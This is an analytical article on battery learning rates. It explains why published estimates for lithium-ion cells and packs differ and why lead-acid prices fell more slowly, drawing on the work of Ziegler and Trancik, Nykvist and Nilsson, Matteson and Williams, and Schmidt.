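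| First year of data | Published learning rates |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 14%, 15%, 15% |
| 1993 | 17%, 21%, 22% |
| 1995 | 30%, 30%, 30% |
| 2000 or 2001 | 19%, 25% |

The pattern is striking, although the studies also used different prices and some of them shared data. The rates in the first row are low because they include 1991, when Sony had only just begun selling cells. The market, measured in energy, grew more than tenfold the following year, so including 1991 adds about four doublings of production but only one year of falling prices.

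If prices fall steadily by 13% a year, market growth from 1992 to 2016 implies a learning rate of roughly 19%. Starting in 1991 lowers it to about 16%. The high rates in the 1995 row are harder to explain. Several series depart from the steady decline around that year, so their starting price may be unusually high.

The error ranges given with published rates measure how closely prices follow the fitted line, not how much the line would change with other years or another source. Schmidt and his colleagues published learning rates of 30% for 1995 to 2011, 21% for 1993 to 2005 and 19% for 2001 to 2015, from three different sets of small-cell prices. Each has an error of plus or minus 3 percentage points, so the 30% is well outside the other two ranges.

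Including later years also changes the annual rate. According to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year*, the average pack cost about $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010, in 2025 dollars. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) gives a price of $108 for 2025. The two figures imply an average decline of 16% a year, twice the 8% recorded in the final year.

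A learning rate estimated from 1995 to 2005 data can be correct for those years but misleading when a forecaster quotes it, without the dates, as the learning rate of lithium-ion batteries.

### Different ways to count production

A learning rate also depends on what the analyst counts as production. Most studies add up the energy capacity of all the cells made. Ziegler and Trancik preferred to count the cells themselves, and they compared the alternatives for 1992 to 2016:

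| Prices used | Production of cylindrical cells | Production of all cells | Energy capacity of all cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylindrical cells | 24.0% ± 1.1 | 21.7% ± 0.9 | 20.1% ± 0.9 |
| All cells | not calculated | 20.4% ± 1.4 | 18.9% ± 1.3 |

Measuring production by energy capacity instead of number of cells lowers the learning rate by about 1.5 percentage points. Total energy capacity grew faster than the number of cells, so the same fall in price is spread over more doublings of production. Ziegler and Trancik consider the lower rate an underestimate. In their view, fitting more energy into a cell is a result of research and experience, so it should not also count as extra production.

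That is reasonable for measuring learning, but energy is often the more practical unit for forecasting because companies announce the capacity of new factories in gigawatt-hours. Either unit works as long as the forecaster uses the same one for the learning rate and for future production.

Some studies mistakenly compared the price of cylindrical cells with the production of all cells. Total production grew faster than cylindrical production, so the mismatch lowers the learning rate from 24.0% to 21.7%, or to 20.1% if production is measured in energy.

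Rates also differ because some are based on cumulative production and others on yearly production. Yearly output doubled fewer times than cumulative output, so it gives higher rates. In Ziegler and Trancik's data, the price of all cells fell by 24.3% for each doubling of yearly output, compared with 20.4% for cumulative output. For cylindrical cells, the figures are 29.5% and 24.0%. Yearly output is closer to a measure of economies of scale, while cumulative output is meant to stand for experience. Some researchers call both results a learning rate, which makes them look comparable.

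The highest figure in the list of earlier studies, a 35% fall in price per doubling of production, shows another problem. It comes from analysts at the bank Berenberg, who in 2016 fitted a straight line to price and production on ordinary axes:

price = 718 − 15.6 × production in gigawatt-hours

On a straight line, the percentage fall in price per doubling grows as production rises, so no single percentage can describe it. The line also reaches a price of zero at 46 gigawatt-hours, which is less than the yearly output of 50 gigawatt-hours that Tesla and Panasonic were already planning for a single factory.

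### Errors in the prices

Some of the disagreement comes from prices that analysts recorded or converted badly. Researchers who buy a handful of cells for a laboratory pay much more per cell than a laptop manufacturer does, so the prices they pay are a poor guide to the industry's prices. Ziegler and Trancik used such single-year records only as a check. A dataset that relied on small purchases in its early years and on industry averages later would exaggerate the decline in prices.

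Currency conversion is a particular risk because Japan made most of the early cells. One series published by Citigroup converts METI's prices for 1995 to 2011 at a fixed 100 yen to the dollar. The actual rate averaged about 94 in 1995 and 80 in 2011, so the fixed rate understates dollar prices in both years, and by more in 2011. This adds about one percentage point to the annual decline.

Not correcting for inflation has the opposite effect. At 2% inflation, a real decline of 13% a year appears as a decline of 11.3%. Some of the earlier studies corrected for inflation and others did not.

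Errors of one or two percentage points a year are small compared with a range of 4.8% to 23%, but they still matter for a forecast. After 20 years, a price that falls by 11.3% a year is almost 50% higher than one that falls by 13% a year.

### Car battery packs

The lowest learning rates in wide use come from Nykvist and Nilsson (2015), in *Rapidly falling costs of battery packs for electric vehicles*. Car manufacturers did not disclose what they were paying for complete packs, so Nykvist and Nilsson gathered 85 estimates for 2007 to 2014 from journals, consultancies, news reports and company statements. After removing duplicates and figures with no stated method, they had 53.

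Across the industry, the estimated cost fell by 14% a year (plus or minus 6), from over $1,000 per kilowatt-hour to about $410. For the manufacturers that sold the most electric cars, it fell by 8% a year (plus or minus 8), to about $300. The second rate is based on 15 estimates, and its error range extends to zero.

Nykvist and Nilsson considered the 8% a better guide to the future because they thought the 14% partly reflected corrections to earlier estimates that had been too high. Any study based on outsiders' estimates has this problem, since the estimates can fall either because batteries get cheaper or because the estimators become better informed.

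One study of battery packs found learning rates of only 9% for the industry and 6% for the market leaders, less than half of what Ziegler and Trancik found for cells. Rates tend to be lower for packs than for cells, but this is not the main reason for the gap, because the annual decline was 14% for packs, slightly faster than the 13% for cells.

Most of the gap comes from how quickly production grew. A 14% annual decline and a 9% learning rate together imply that cumulative production roughly tripled each year. If it had grown by 50% a year instead, the same annual decline would have meant a learning rate of 23%.

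Production grew so fast partly because Nykvist and Nilsson counted only batteries for electric cars, which had hardly existed before 2008. The cells in those batteries came from an industry that had been making lithium-ion batteries since 1991. If they had included that earlier output, they would have found far fewer doublings and a much higher learning rate. Counting only car batteries makes sense for the skills of assembling packs, but much less for the cells.

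Their method also makes the learning rates look more certain than they are. Fitting the cost estimates directly to cumulative production explained less than a tenth of the variation. They therefore replaced the estimates with four points from their own fitted trend, one for each year from 2011 to 2014, which raised the share explained to 99%.

That near-perfect fit was almost guaranteed, because the four points lie on a smooth exponential curve and will line up with any production series that grows at a steady rate. The 9% learning rate is in effect the 14% annual decline converted with the industry's growth rate, and it has the same uncertainty. An annual decline anywhere between 8% and 20% corresponds to a learning rate between about 5% and 13%. Nykvist and Nilsson do warn readers to account for the uncertainty in the original costs.

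### Patents as a second factor

Kittner, Lill and Kammen (2017), in *Energy storage deployment and innovation for the clean energy transition*, questioned whether production alone explained falling prices. They assembled data on consumer cells from 1991 to 2015, covering average prices, production and the number of international patent applications, which they used as a measure of innovation.

They first related price to one factor at a time. Price fell 15.5% with each doubling of cumulative production, 17.3% with each doubling of yearly production, and 31.4% with each doubling of cumulative patents. The 15.5% is below Ziegler and Trancik's 18.9% for production measured in energy, as one would expect from data that begin in 1991.

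They then put yearly production and patents into one model, in which the price falls by 16.9% for each doubling of yearly production and by another 2.0% for every 100 patents. They assumed 444 patents a year for their projections. At that pace, patents would lower the price by almost 9% a year even if production stopped growing.

The difficulty is that production and patents rose together, with a correlation of 0.96. When two factors move so closely, a regression has little information for deciding which of them lowered the price. Kittner and colleagues tried to solve this in two steps. They first predicted patents (I) from the logarithm of production (Q), which left a remainder, η, that production could not explain. They then related the logarithm of price (P) to production and the remainder:

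I = α₀ + α₁Q + η

P = β₀ + β₁Q + β₂η

Finally, they replaced η in the second equation with I − α₀ − α₁Q, to get a formula in terms of production and patents:

P = (β₀ − β₂α₀) + (β₁ − β₂α₁)Q + β₂I

The remainder is uncorrelated with production, but production and the remainder together contain the same information as production and patents. The final formula is therefore the same one that an ordinary regression on production and patents would give, and the extra step does not clarify how much each factor contributed.

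The combined model also fits less closely than patents alone, explaining 94.7% of the variation in price rather than 98.6%, after adjusting for the number of factors. Kittner and colleagues preferred it because the simpler models predicted prices that were too high for 2010 to 2015. That is a fair reason to use it for forecasting, but it doesn't show that the model has separated the two causes.

An older study suggests how unstable the split between production and patents can be. According to Ziegler and Trancik's list, Mayer and colleagues found in 2012 that the price fell by 14% per doubling of cumulative production from 1991 to 2005. When they added patents, the decline per doubling of production dropped to 8%, and each doubling of patents accounted for a 27% decline. In Kittner and colleagues' model, adding patents only reduced the effect of production from 17.3% to 16.9%. The two studies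 measured production differently and entered patents in different forms, and these choices had a large effect on the results.

A one-factor learning rate describes how price and production moved together. A two-factor model is meant to estimate how much the price would have fallen if production had grown without the patents. Governments need that estimate to choose between paying for research and subsidising purchases. Kittner and colleagues recommend spending more on research, but they note that in solar and wind power, profits from sales paid for much of the companies' research. If the same is true of batteries, a subsidy for buyers would produce patents too, and no regression on these 25 years of data could separate the effects of production and patents.

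## Why did lithium-ion prices fall so much faster than lead-acid prices?

Lithium-ion cells became about 13% cheaper each year between 1992 and 2016, compared with about 3% for lead-acid batteries between 1950 and 2005. In *Residual learning rates in lead-acid batteries*, Matteson and Williams (2015) removed the cost of materials and found a learning rate of 20% for lead-acid, which is close to the usual estimates for lithium-ion cells. This gives reason to doubt that lead-acid prices fell more slowly because manufacturers learned less from experience.

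### Taking out the cost of lead

Developers of new batteries often aim to match the price of lead-acid because it is so low. Matteson and Williams wanted to know whether that price was changing. If it keeps falling and a start-up needs ten years to match today's price, its battery will still be too expensive by then.

In an ordinary experience curve fitted to lead-acid data from 1989 to 2012, cumulative production explained only 17% of the variation in cost for small batteries and 5% for larger systems. A forecaster could easily conclude from this that lead-acid costs no longer responded to experience.

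The price of lead is a large part of the reason lead-acid prices fell more slowly. EnerSys' *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report of a large maker of industrial batteries, describes lead as a commodity whose price changes daily, and the company uses forward contracts to stabilize part of its costs. If a manufacturer finds a cheaper way to cast plates in the same year that lead becomes more expensive, the price of the battery may not fall.

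Matteson and Williams therefore split the cost of a battery in two:

total cost = material cost + residual cost

Residual cost is the cost of labour, energy, equipment and everything else except materials. It made up between 41% and 86% of the total, depending on the year. An experience curve fitted to residual cost alone, using a four-year running average to smooth out swings in material costs, gave a learning rate of 20%. R² rose to 0.78 for small batteries and 0.74 for large ones.

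Suppose a battery costs $100, half of it for materials. When cumulative production doubles, the residual cost (everything except materials) falls by 20%, from $50 to $40, so the battery costs $90. If materials then become 20% more expensive, they cost $60 and the total returns to $100. The manufacturer has still cut its residual cost by 20%, but a chart of battery prices would show no learning.

The size of the effect depends on how much of the cost is residual. The 20% applies only to that part, so a smaller residual share means a smaller fall in the total, and a smaller rise in material costs is enough to cancel it:

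| Residual share of cost | Fall in total cost per doubling | Rise in material cost that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | 8% | 14% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 86% | 17% | 123% |

Learning also lowers the price by a smaller percentage with each doubling. If the materials in the $100 battery always cost $50, the first doubling cuts the price by 10%, the fifth by 6% and the tenth by 2%. The price approaches $50 and can't go below it unless the battery uses less material or the material gets cheaper.

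### How reliable is the 20%?

The four-year average makes the fit look better than it would on yearly data because it smooths out ups and downs the curve doesn't explain. If the errors in different years were independent, averaging four of them would cut their variance to a quarter, which would raise an R² of 0.45 to 0.77 without changing the learning rate. Neighbouring points also share three of their four years, so 24 years of data contain only six averages that don't overlap.

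Still, averaging probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. By the same rough calculation, it would have raised the R² of the ordinary experience curve from 0.17 to 0.45 for small batteries and from 0.05 to 0.17 for large ones, well below what Matteson and Williams got. Averaging also makes practical sense, because a company that holds stocks of lead or fixes the price of lead in advance doesn't pay the current market price for the lead in its batteries. Subtracting the market price just after a sharp rise would therefore make the residual cost look too small.

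A more serious objection is that Matteson and Williams assumed the amount of lead in a battery was constant, as Ding, Zhou and Zhou point out in *Experience Learning in Lead-Acid Batteries*. By their own figures, a kilowatt-hour of capacity required more than 20 kilograms of lead between 1985 and 1994, 17.5 kilograms between 1995 and 2007, and less after that.

Assuming a constant amount of lead can make the residual cost appear to fall faster than it did. At $2 a kilogram, cutting lead from 20 to 17.5 kilograms per kilowatt-hour saves $5. An analyst who assumes 17.5 kilograms throughout would include that $5 in the residual cost of the early batteries. If the true residual cost stayed at $40, the calculated one would fall from $45 to $40, and the analyst could mistake the saving in lead for better manufacturing. This error may account for some of the 20%.

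Ding and colleagues then estimated the residual learning rate separately for each period. They got about 10% for 1985 to 1994 and 19% for 1995 to 2007. From 2008 to 2014, the residual cost rose by about 22% per doubling, although the fit for those years was poor. Their conclusion gives a range of 14% to 19%, which doesn't match these results. The individual figures therefore deserve little weight, but they suggest that the 20% figure may not hold in every period.

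Subtracting material costs also assumes that the battery industry doesn't affect the price of lead. *Lead batteries for utility energy storage* (May, Davidson and Monahov, 2017) reports that batteries use 85% of all lead produced, so a boom in battery production could raise the price of lead while lowering the residual cost. Recycling, which supplies 60% of lead production, reduces this effect, but an experience curve for the residual cost alone would miss it.

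A learning rate near 20% for lead-acid manufacturing is thus plausible but uncertain. The 20% rate for lithium-ion instead describes the whole price of a cell. Schmidt's rate for the whole price of lead-acid is only 4%.

### The same learning rate at two growth rates

Even with identical learning rates, lead-acid prices would have fallen much more slowly because the industry was growing more slowly. If factories have produced the same number of batteries every year for 50 years, another year adds only 2% to cumulative production.

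The yearly market for lithium-ion cells, by contrast, grew by about 48% a year between 1992 and 2016. The table applies a 20% learning rate to two imaginary batteries that each start at $100. The slow growth rate is illustrative and was not measured from the lead-acid industry.

| | Cumulative production grows 5% a year | Cumulative production grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Annual decline | 1.6% | 12.2% |
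| Doublings in 24 years | 1.7 | 14 |
| Price after 24 years, if the whole cost falls with experience | $69 | $4 |
| Price after 24 years, if $50 of materials stays fixed | $84 | $52 |

With slow growth and fixed material costs, the price falls by 16% in 24 years, or 0.7% a year. A few years of expensive lead could hide that decline. This also helps explain why the ordinary experience curve fits poorly. The data from 1989 to 2012 may contain fewer than two doublings, so a regression had little learning to detect among the swings in the price of lead.

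Koh and Magee's 3% a year is rather fast by this standard. At that rate, the price falls to about 19% of its 1950 level by 2005. If materials made up half the cost in 1950 and their cost never changed, the price could not have fallen below 50% of that level, however fast production grew. Unless materials made up less than a fifth of the cost in 1950, cheaper lead, or less of it in each battery, must have contributed to the decline.

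In the bottom row of the table, rapid growth with half the cost fixed only brings the price down to $52. But the price of lithium-ion cells fell by about 97%, so the cost of their materials must have fallen too.

### What made lithium-ion cells cheaper?

Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021), in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, worked out where the savings came from. They compared two typical 18650 cells designed to hold as much energy as possible, one representing 1995 to 2000 and the other 2010 to 2015. They used about 280 sources, including reports by researchers who had cut cells open and weighed the contents.

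Their model adds up the cost of making one cell and divides it by the energy the cell can store:

cost per kilowatt-hour = (C_mass + C_area + C_hardware + C_plant) ÷ (yield × charge × voltage)

C_mass covers the two electrode materials and the electrolyte, which the manufacturer buys by weight. C_area covers the metal foils that carry current and the separator between the electrodes. C_hardware covers the can, terminals and safety parts. C_plant covers labour, electricity, equipment and overheads, and falls as factories get larger. The yield is the share of finished cells that pass inspection. Charge is in thousands of ampere-hours, so multiplying it by voltage gives kilowatt-hours.

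The modeled cost, based on typical values for each period, fell from $810 per kilowatt-hour in the late 1990s to $210 in the early 2010s.

Dividing the $600 saving among its causes takes some care, because the causes multiply each other. A larger factory saves less money per kilowatt-hour if each cell already stores more energy. Ziegler and colleagues handled this by giving each part of the cost a representative value between its starting and final levels, the logarithmic mean:

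C̃ = (C₂ − C₁) ÷ ln(C₂ ÷ C₁)

They then multiplied the logarithmic mean of each cost by the logarithm of the factor by which each variable had changed that cost. Plant costs, for example, fell from about $200 to $43 per kilowatt-hour, which gives a logarithmic mean of $102. Typical factories grew from 27 million to 120 million cells a year. In the model, plant cost per cell is inversely proportional to factory size raised to the power of 0.3, so larger factories saved 102 × 0.3 × ln(120 ÷ 27), or about $46 per kilowatt-hour, which is 7.6% of the $600.

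The same calculation for every variable gave this breakdown, in which the cathode is the electrode made of metal oxide:

| Change | Share of the cost decline |
|---|---|
| More charge in a cell of the same size | 38% |
| Fuller use of the charge the cathode can hold | 9.5% |
| Cheaper cathode materials | 18% |
| Other materials and parts becoming cheaper | 21% |
| Larger factories and other savings in plant costs | 14% |
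| Less waste in manufacturing | 2% |
| Larger foil area, which raised costs | −2.5% |

Nearly half of the saving came from higher energy density. By Ziegler and colleagues' figures, the usable energy in an 18650 cell roughly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.9 watt-hours. The same can and the same amount of labour now produced a cell with twice the energy, so their cost per kilowatt-hour halved even if their prices stayed the same.

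The two main savings, using less material and paying less for it, both lowered the cost of the cathode. The early cell needed about 2.4 kilograms of active cathode material per kilowatt-hour, at $87 a kilogram, while the later one needed 1.6 kilograms at $40. This cut the cost of the material from about $206 to $64 per kilowatt-hour, before waste. The price per kilogram fell partly because manufacturers replaced some of the cobalt with cheaper metals such as nickel and manganese.

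Materials played a very different role in lithium-ion costs than in lead-acid costs. Materials and parts made up 75% of the cost of the early lithium-ion cell and 80% of the later one. Their cost fell from about $610 to $167 per kilowatt-hour, almost as steeply as plant costs. Removing materials from lithium-ion prices, as Matteson and Williams did for lead-acid, would also remove about three-quarters of the saving.

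Ziegler and colleagues also divided the decline by the kind of effort behind it, attributing 54% to public and private research and development, 30% to economies of scale, 2% to learning-by-doing and 14% to other causes. Chemistry and materials science accounted for over 90% of the research share. Research remained the largest contributor for roughly two decades. *The reasons behind lithium-ion batteries' rapid cost decline* (Chandler, 2021) reports Ziegler's comment that some analysts had expected research to matter less once the batteries were on sale.

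The 54% figure depends on how Ziegler and colleagues classified the causes. They counted work on pilot production lines as research, and limited learning-by-doing to improvements from routine commercial production. If an engineer worked out how to pack more material into a cell after years on the factory floor, that improvement would probably have counted as research. They also assumed that research, scale and other causes contributed equally to the fall in electrode material prices. When they tried extreme alternatives, research was still the largest contributor in nearly every case.

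The breakdown's starting point is less certain. The average price of cylindrical cells from 1995 to 2000 was $2,140 per kilowatt-hour, far above the estimated cost of $810. Most of the early data on materials came from close to 2000, when the price had already dropped to $990, so the breakdown describes the decline after about 2000 better than the steep fall before it.

### Why does a lead-acid battery need so much lead?

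Lead-acid batteries could in principle have saved material in the same way. In the reaction that May and colleagues give, two atoms of lead, one in each electrode, release two electrons at about 2.05 volts. That requires 3.8 kilograms of lead per kilowatt-hour. According to Ding and colleagues' figures, real batteries have used more than four times as much.

Some of the extra lead takes no part in the reaction because it forms the grids that hold the active material in place and carry the current. Some of the active material also goes unused, because the lead sulfate that forms during discharge conducts electricity poorly and the acid gets weaker. According to an announcement about research at Argonne National Laboratory, carried by Power Systems Design, lead batteries perform at less than half their potential because of problems with lead sulfate.

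Manufacturers can't remove the spare lead without shortening the battery's life. According to Babinec, they add surplus active material to compensate for its instability, and the number of cycles a battery lasts falls sharply as users draw out more of the charge. Grid corrosion also limits battery life, so a thinner grid would save lead but leave less metal to corrode before the battery fails.

More recently, Effat, Knehr and colleagues (2026), in *Consortium for Lead Battery Leadership*, used powerful X-rays to examine more than 500 electrodes, many of them from industry, and found two main ways that lead-acid batteries fail. In the negative electrode, lead sulfate that no longer reacts builds up at the bottom of the cell, where the acid is most concentrated. In the positive electrode, the lead dioxide crystals change form and grow until the material softens and falls off.

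Researchers were still working this out in 2026, perhaps because lead-acid's main customers had little need for an answer. A car battery delivers short bursts of power and spends most of its life nearly full. Babinec notes that energy efficiency is irrelevant for this use, and that makers overdesign the cell so that it lasts. Laptop and phone makers wanted more energy in the same space. Research to achieve that also made each kilowatt-hour of lithium-ion storage cheaper, whereas research on starting engines reliably on cold mornings did much less to lower the cost per kilowatt-hour of lead-acid.

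Lead-acid research did produce benefits that price per kilowatt-hour doesn't measure. May and colleagues report that lead-acid batteries that are seldom fully recharged last much longer than they did 20 years earlier, partly because manufacturers added carbon to the negative electrode.

### Which explanations can the evidence separate?

Four possible explanations are that lead-acid is older, its production grew more slowly, raw materials make up more of its cost, and it received less useful research.

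The share of materials in a battery's cost does not by itself explain why lithium-ion prices fell faster. Materials made up more of the cost of lithium-ion cells (75% to 80%) than of lead-acid batteries (14% to 59%), yet lithium-ion cells still became much cheaper. The two shares are not fully comparable, because Ziegler and colleagues counted everything a cell maker buys as materials, including processed powders and finished cans. The suppliers of those goods can also lower their costs by learning and expanding their factories. Lead is a traded metal, and manufacturing accounts for far less of its price. The share of materials therefore matters less than whether a manufacturer can use less of them or switch to cheaper ones, and the lithium-ion evidence supports this explanation well.

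Slow growth is a strong explanation for the gap in annual rates if production really does lower costs. The breakdown for lithium-ion only partly supports that assumption. Economies of scale and learning-by-doing, which depend most directly on production, account for about a third of the decline. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) criticises ordinary experience curves for attributing every saving to cumulative production, whatever its cause. But a growing market gives companies both the money and the motive for research, so some of the 54% may be an indirect result of growth, though the cost model can't show how much.

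The effect of age is even harder to separate from the effect of growth. Lithium-ion was young and growing fast throughout its price record, while lead-acid was old and probably growing slowly in the years that Matteson and Williams studied. Prices from the first decades of lead-acid would show how the industry behaved when it was young, but Koh and Magee found no reliable cost data from before 1945. A long slowdown in lithium-ion production would provide another test. If lithium-ion's learning rate stayed near 20% while its annual price decline shrank, that would suggest growth mattered more than age.

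Ziegler and colleagues measured how much research contributed to the decline in lithium-ion costs, but a fair comparison would need the same breakdown for lead-acid. Even then, it would be hard to tell a lack of research effort from a lack of options. Lithium-ion batteries are a family, and their makers can change the metals in the cathode while keeping much of the cell and the factory. A lead-acid battery, by definition, has lead in both electrodes. If engineers replaced the lead with something cheaper, statisticians would record the result as a new technology, and the savings would not appear in lead-acid prices.

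### Could lead-acid still become much cheaper?

Babinec expects that, without extra research, the lead-acid batteries in a large grid installation will fall from $219 per kilowatt-hour in 2021 to $206 in 2030. That is 0.7% a year, the same rate as in the earlier example with slow growth and fixed material costs. Matteson and Williams were right that start-ups have to compete with a falling lead-acid price, but at this pace it falls by only about 7% in ten years.

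Babinec's team also asked 39 specialists, mostly from the lead battery industry, what more research could achieve. They expected new manufacturing methods to cut battery costs by 25%, redesigned current collectors by 21% and new active materials by 15%. Some other proposals, such as new additives and electrolytes, would make the batteries 6% to 8% more expensive but longer-lasting. The team considered some of the estimates optimistic, and the specialists who supplied them would benefit from the research funding. The best combinations of proposals would cost about $176 million on average, less than half a percent of the industry's yearly sales.

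Most of the hoped-for improvement is in cycle life. Babinec's baseline battery lasts 1,370 cycles, while the target in the Consortium for Battery Innovation's *CBI 2021 technical roadmap* (2021) is 5,000 cycles with deep discharge. A longer life would reduce the levelized cost of storage, which is lifetime cost divided by the energy delivered, without necessarily changing the price per kilowatt-hour of capacity. In an example from Ma and Wu's *Techno-Economic Pathways to Low-Cost Lead Batteries for Grid Energy Storage* (2026), batteries account for 56% of the levelized cost and other investment for 36%. Halving the battery price would therefore lower the levelized cost by 28%. A longer life would spread both kinds of investment over more energy.

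Lead-acid manufacturers could also save money in the factory. BEST Magazine's *BCI shifts focus to energy storage as the natural market* attributes half or more of a battery factory's energy bill to formation, the first charge that turns the paste into working electrodes. Bipolar designs, in which neighbouring cells share a plate, could remove some of the lead that only carries current.

Building more lead-acid batteries is unlikely by itself to lower their price much. If the industry makes 500 gigawatt-hours a year and has long grown by 5% annually, it has already made about 10,500 gigawatt-hours. Doubling that total would take another 14 years and, if materials make up half the cost, would cut the price by 10%. If power grids ordered an extra 100 gigawatt-hours every year, the total would double only about a year sooner.

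## What happens when both batteries are put on one experience-curve chart?

Most studies cover one type of battery, and they differ in the years, currency and measure of production they use. *The future cost of electrical energy storage based on experience rates* (Schmidt, Hawkes and colleagues, 2017) applied one method to eleven storage technologies. Schmidt's 2019 thesis documents the data for nearly the same set, and Kittner and colleagues, including Schmidt, updated the curves in 2020.

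The updated chart has eleven curves but fewer kinds of device, because some batteries have separate curves for different uses. Lithium-ion has four curves and lead-acid has two. The others are for pumped hydro, nickel-metal hydride batteries, redox flow batteries (which store energy in tanks of liquid), electrolysers (which use electricity to make hydrogen) and fuel cells (which turn hydrogen back into electricity).

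For each curve, the researchers collected prices per kilowatt-hour of capacity and the cumulative capacity installed worldwide. If they had only one country's capacity figures, they scaled them up to the world. The six curves for lead-acid and lithium-ion gave these learning rates, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Battery and use | Level of assembly | Years | Data points | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
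| Lead-acid, several uses | Module | 1989–2012 | 21 | 4% ± 6 |
| Lead-acid, homes | Installed system | 2013–2016 | 4 | 13% ± 5 |
| Lithium-ion, consumer electronics | Battery | 1995–2016 | 22 | 30% ± 2 |
| Lithium-ion, electric vehicles | Pack | 2010–2018 | 9 | 21% ± 4 |
| Lithium-ion, homes | Installed system | 2013–2017 | 5 | 15% ± 4 |
| Lithium-ion, utilities | Installed system | 2010–2017 | 8 | 16% ± 5 |

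A forecaster who compares lead-acid modules with lithium-ion vehicle packs would conclude that lithium-ion has five times the learning rate, but would see almost no difference when comparing the two home systems.

### Where the 4% for lead-acid comes from

The lead-acid module prices come from a US producer price index for large lead-acid batteries, the kind used for backup power and heavy vehicles. Schmidt found no economy-wide production figures, so he used lead consumption instead. He assumed that 80% of the lead used in the United States went into batteries, and that the country accounted for 30% of world lead use.

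Schmidt took the price index and the method for estimating production from Matteson and Williams, so his 4% is not independent evidence that lead-acid prices respond weakly to production. Matteson and Williams's 20% doesn't contradict his figure, because it applies only to residual cost.

Estimating production from lead use could bias the learning rate. The estimate uses a constant 30% for the US share of world lead use. If that share fell, the estimate would understate the growth in world production. It would also do so by using a constant amount of lead per kilowatt-hour, which Ding and colleagues criticise because batteries came to need less lead. In either case, production would have doubled more times than estimated, so the true learning rate would be below 4%.

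These biases are hard to detect because the estimate is imprecise. The regression has an R² of only 0.105 and a p value of 0.153. If price were unrelated to production, chance alone would produce a slope at least this far from zero about 15% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant only when that figure is below 5%.

Schmidt's standard error shows how wide the range is. A learning rate of 4.3% corresponds to w = 0.063 in Wright's law, and the standard error of w is 0.042:

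0.063 ± 1.96 × 0.042 = −0.019 to 0.146

This range corresponds to learning rates of about −1% to 10%. The data are compatible with no learning, but also with a rate of 9%, so they do not prove that lead-acid prices have stopped responding to production.

The interval lies below those of all four lithium-ion series, the lowest of which start at 11%. This supports the view that the full price of lead-acid modules fell less with each doubling than lithium-ion prices did, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the calculation treats errors in different years as independent. When lead is expensive, it tends to stay expensive for several years, so the 21 prices contain less information than 21 independent ones would, and the true interval is probably wider.

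### Why do mature technologies give weak estimates?

An experience curve can only be measured if production changes enough to reveal its slope. The standard error of w is approximately:

standard error = s ÷ (σ × √n)

Here, s is the typical scatter of log price around the line, σ is the standard deviation of log cumulative production, and n is the number of data points. Spreading the same points over twice as many doublings halves the error.

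Suppose two industries each have 24 yearly prices that scatter by about 10% around their trends. Cumulative production grows by 5% a year in one and by 50% a year in the other. The 95% interval for the learning rate is roughly ±8 percentage points in the slow industry and about ±1 in the fast one, even though the price data are equally good.

This is why the advice is to cover a hundredfold rise in production, or between six and seven doublings. An industry growing by 50% a year takes about 11 years to grow that much, while one growing by 5% takes about 94. Schmidt puts cumulative lead-acid capacity above 1,000 gigawatt-hours before 1989, and his projections imply that it reached about 11,000 by the end of the series. The data therefore cover at most an elevenfold rise.

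Only four of the eleven curves meet the hundredfold standard: lithium-ion for consumer electronics, lithium-ion for vehicles, nickel-metal hydride, and fuel cells. Kittner and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the weak results for mature technologies to the small number of doublings. They include alkaline electrolysers among the technologies whose rates they can't distinguish from zero, but Schmidt's appendix gives that curve a p value of 0.008, well below the usual threshold.

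More data might not reveal a hidden decline. Pumped hydro, another mature technology, has a learning rate of −2% (plus or minus 8). Schmidt found in Norwegian cost records that civil works for hydropower plants had become much more expensive. He suggests that builders had to use more remote sites, spend longer on licensing and do more to protect the environment. Lead prices can similarly hide progress in lead-acid manufacturing.

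### Four years of German home batteries

The 13% figure for residential lead-acid systems looks more solid, with an R² of 0.918 and a p value of 0.042. But it comes from only four yearly prices for German home systems, and the last covers half of 2016. Lead-acid's share of new installations had fallen from about half in 2013 to 4% by then, and lithium-ion had taken the rest. Sellers losing customers that quickly may cut prices for reasons other than experience.

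The stated error of plus or minus 5 percentage points is also too small. Schmidt multiplied every standard error by 1.96, which is suitable for a large sample. With four points and two fitted values, the multiplier should be 4.30, which widens the interval to about 1–23%. The same correction widens the range for lithium-ion home systems from 11–18% to 9–20%. It hardly changes the range for lead-acid modules, which have 21 points.

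Even so, the two home systems are the chart's closest like-for-like comparison. They come from the same market, almost the same years and the same level of assembly, and their rates of 13% and 15% are statistically indistinguishable.

We can learn little about the batteries themselves from this similarity, because a home system also needs an inverter, a housing and an electrician, whichever battery it contains. The curves include only the production of home systems, which were new in 2013, although the lead-acid batteries inside them came from an industry more than a century old. If the 13% rate came mostly from cheaper inverters and installation, it would not apply to a forklift battery.

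### Why lithium-ion's rate is lower for installed systems

Lithium-ion's learning rate is 30% for consumer batteries, 21% for vehicle packs and about 15% for installed systems. Kittner and colleagues infer that most of the savings came from experience in making cells, and that the other parts of a system improved more slowly.

The percentage fall in a system's price is the average of the percentage falls in its components' prices, weighted by each component's share of the total. Suppose a $1,000 system contains a $300 pack. If the pack becomes 21% cheaper and everything else 10% cheaper, the system's price falls by $63 + $70 = $133, or 13.3%. This is closer to 10% than to 21% because the pack makes up less than a third of the system's price.

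Each curve also counts only its own product, as Nykvist and Nilsson's did for car packs. If the total capacity of home systems doubles every year while cumulative cell production grows by 25%, a cell with a 20% learning rate gets 6.9% cheaper each year. The cell's price then falls by only 6.9% per doubling on the home-system curve, although its learning rate is still 20%.

The 25% used for illustration is realistic. Kittner and colleagues put the growth of yearly lithium-ion production at 26% between 2010 and 2017, while new uses such as home storage grew much faster. Some of the drop from 30% to 15% may therefore come from how the researchers counted production.

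Their conclusion about cells may also overstate how much cells contributed to the savings. In their indicative cost breakdown, cells and packs make up 30% of the price of an installed system. A 21% fall in the price of that part would lower the system's price by about 6%, but utility systems became 16% cheaper per doubling. If those shares are right, the remaining parts must have become about 14% cheaper as well. Inverters, for example, have a learning rate of 19%. Packs probably made up more of the price in earlier years, so this calculation isn't conclusive, but it casts doubt on whether cells account for nearly all the savings.

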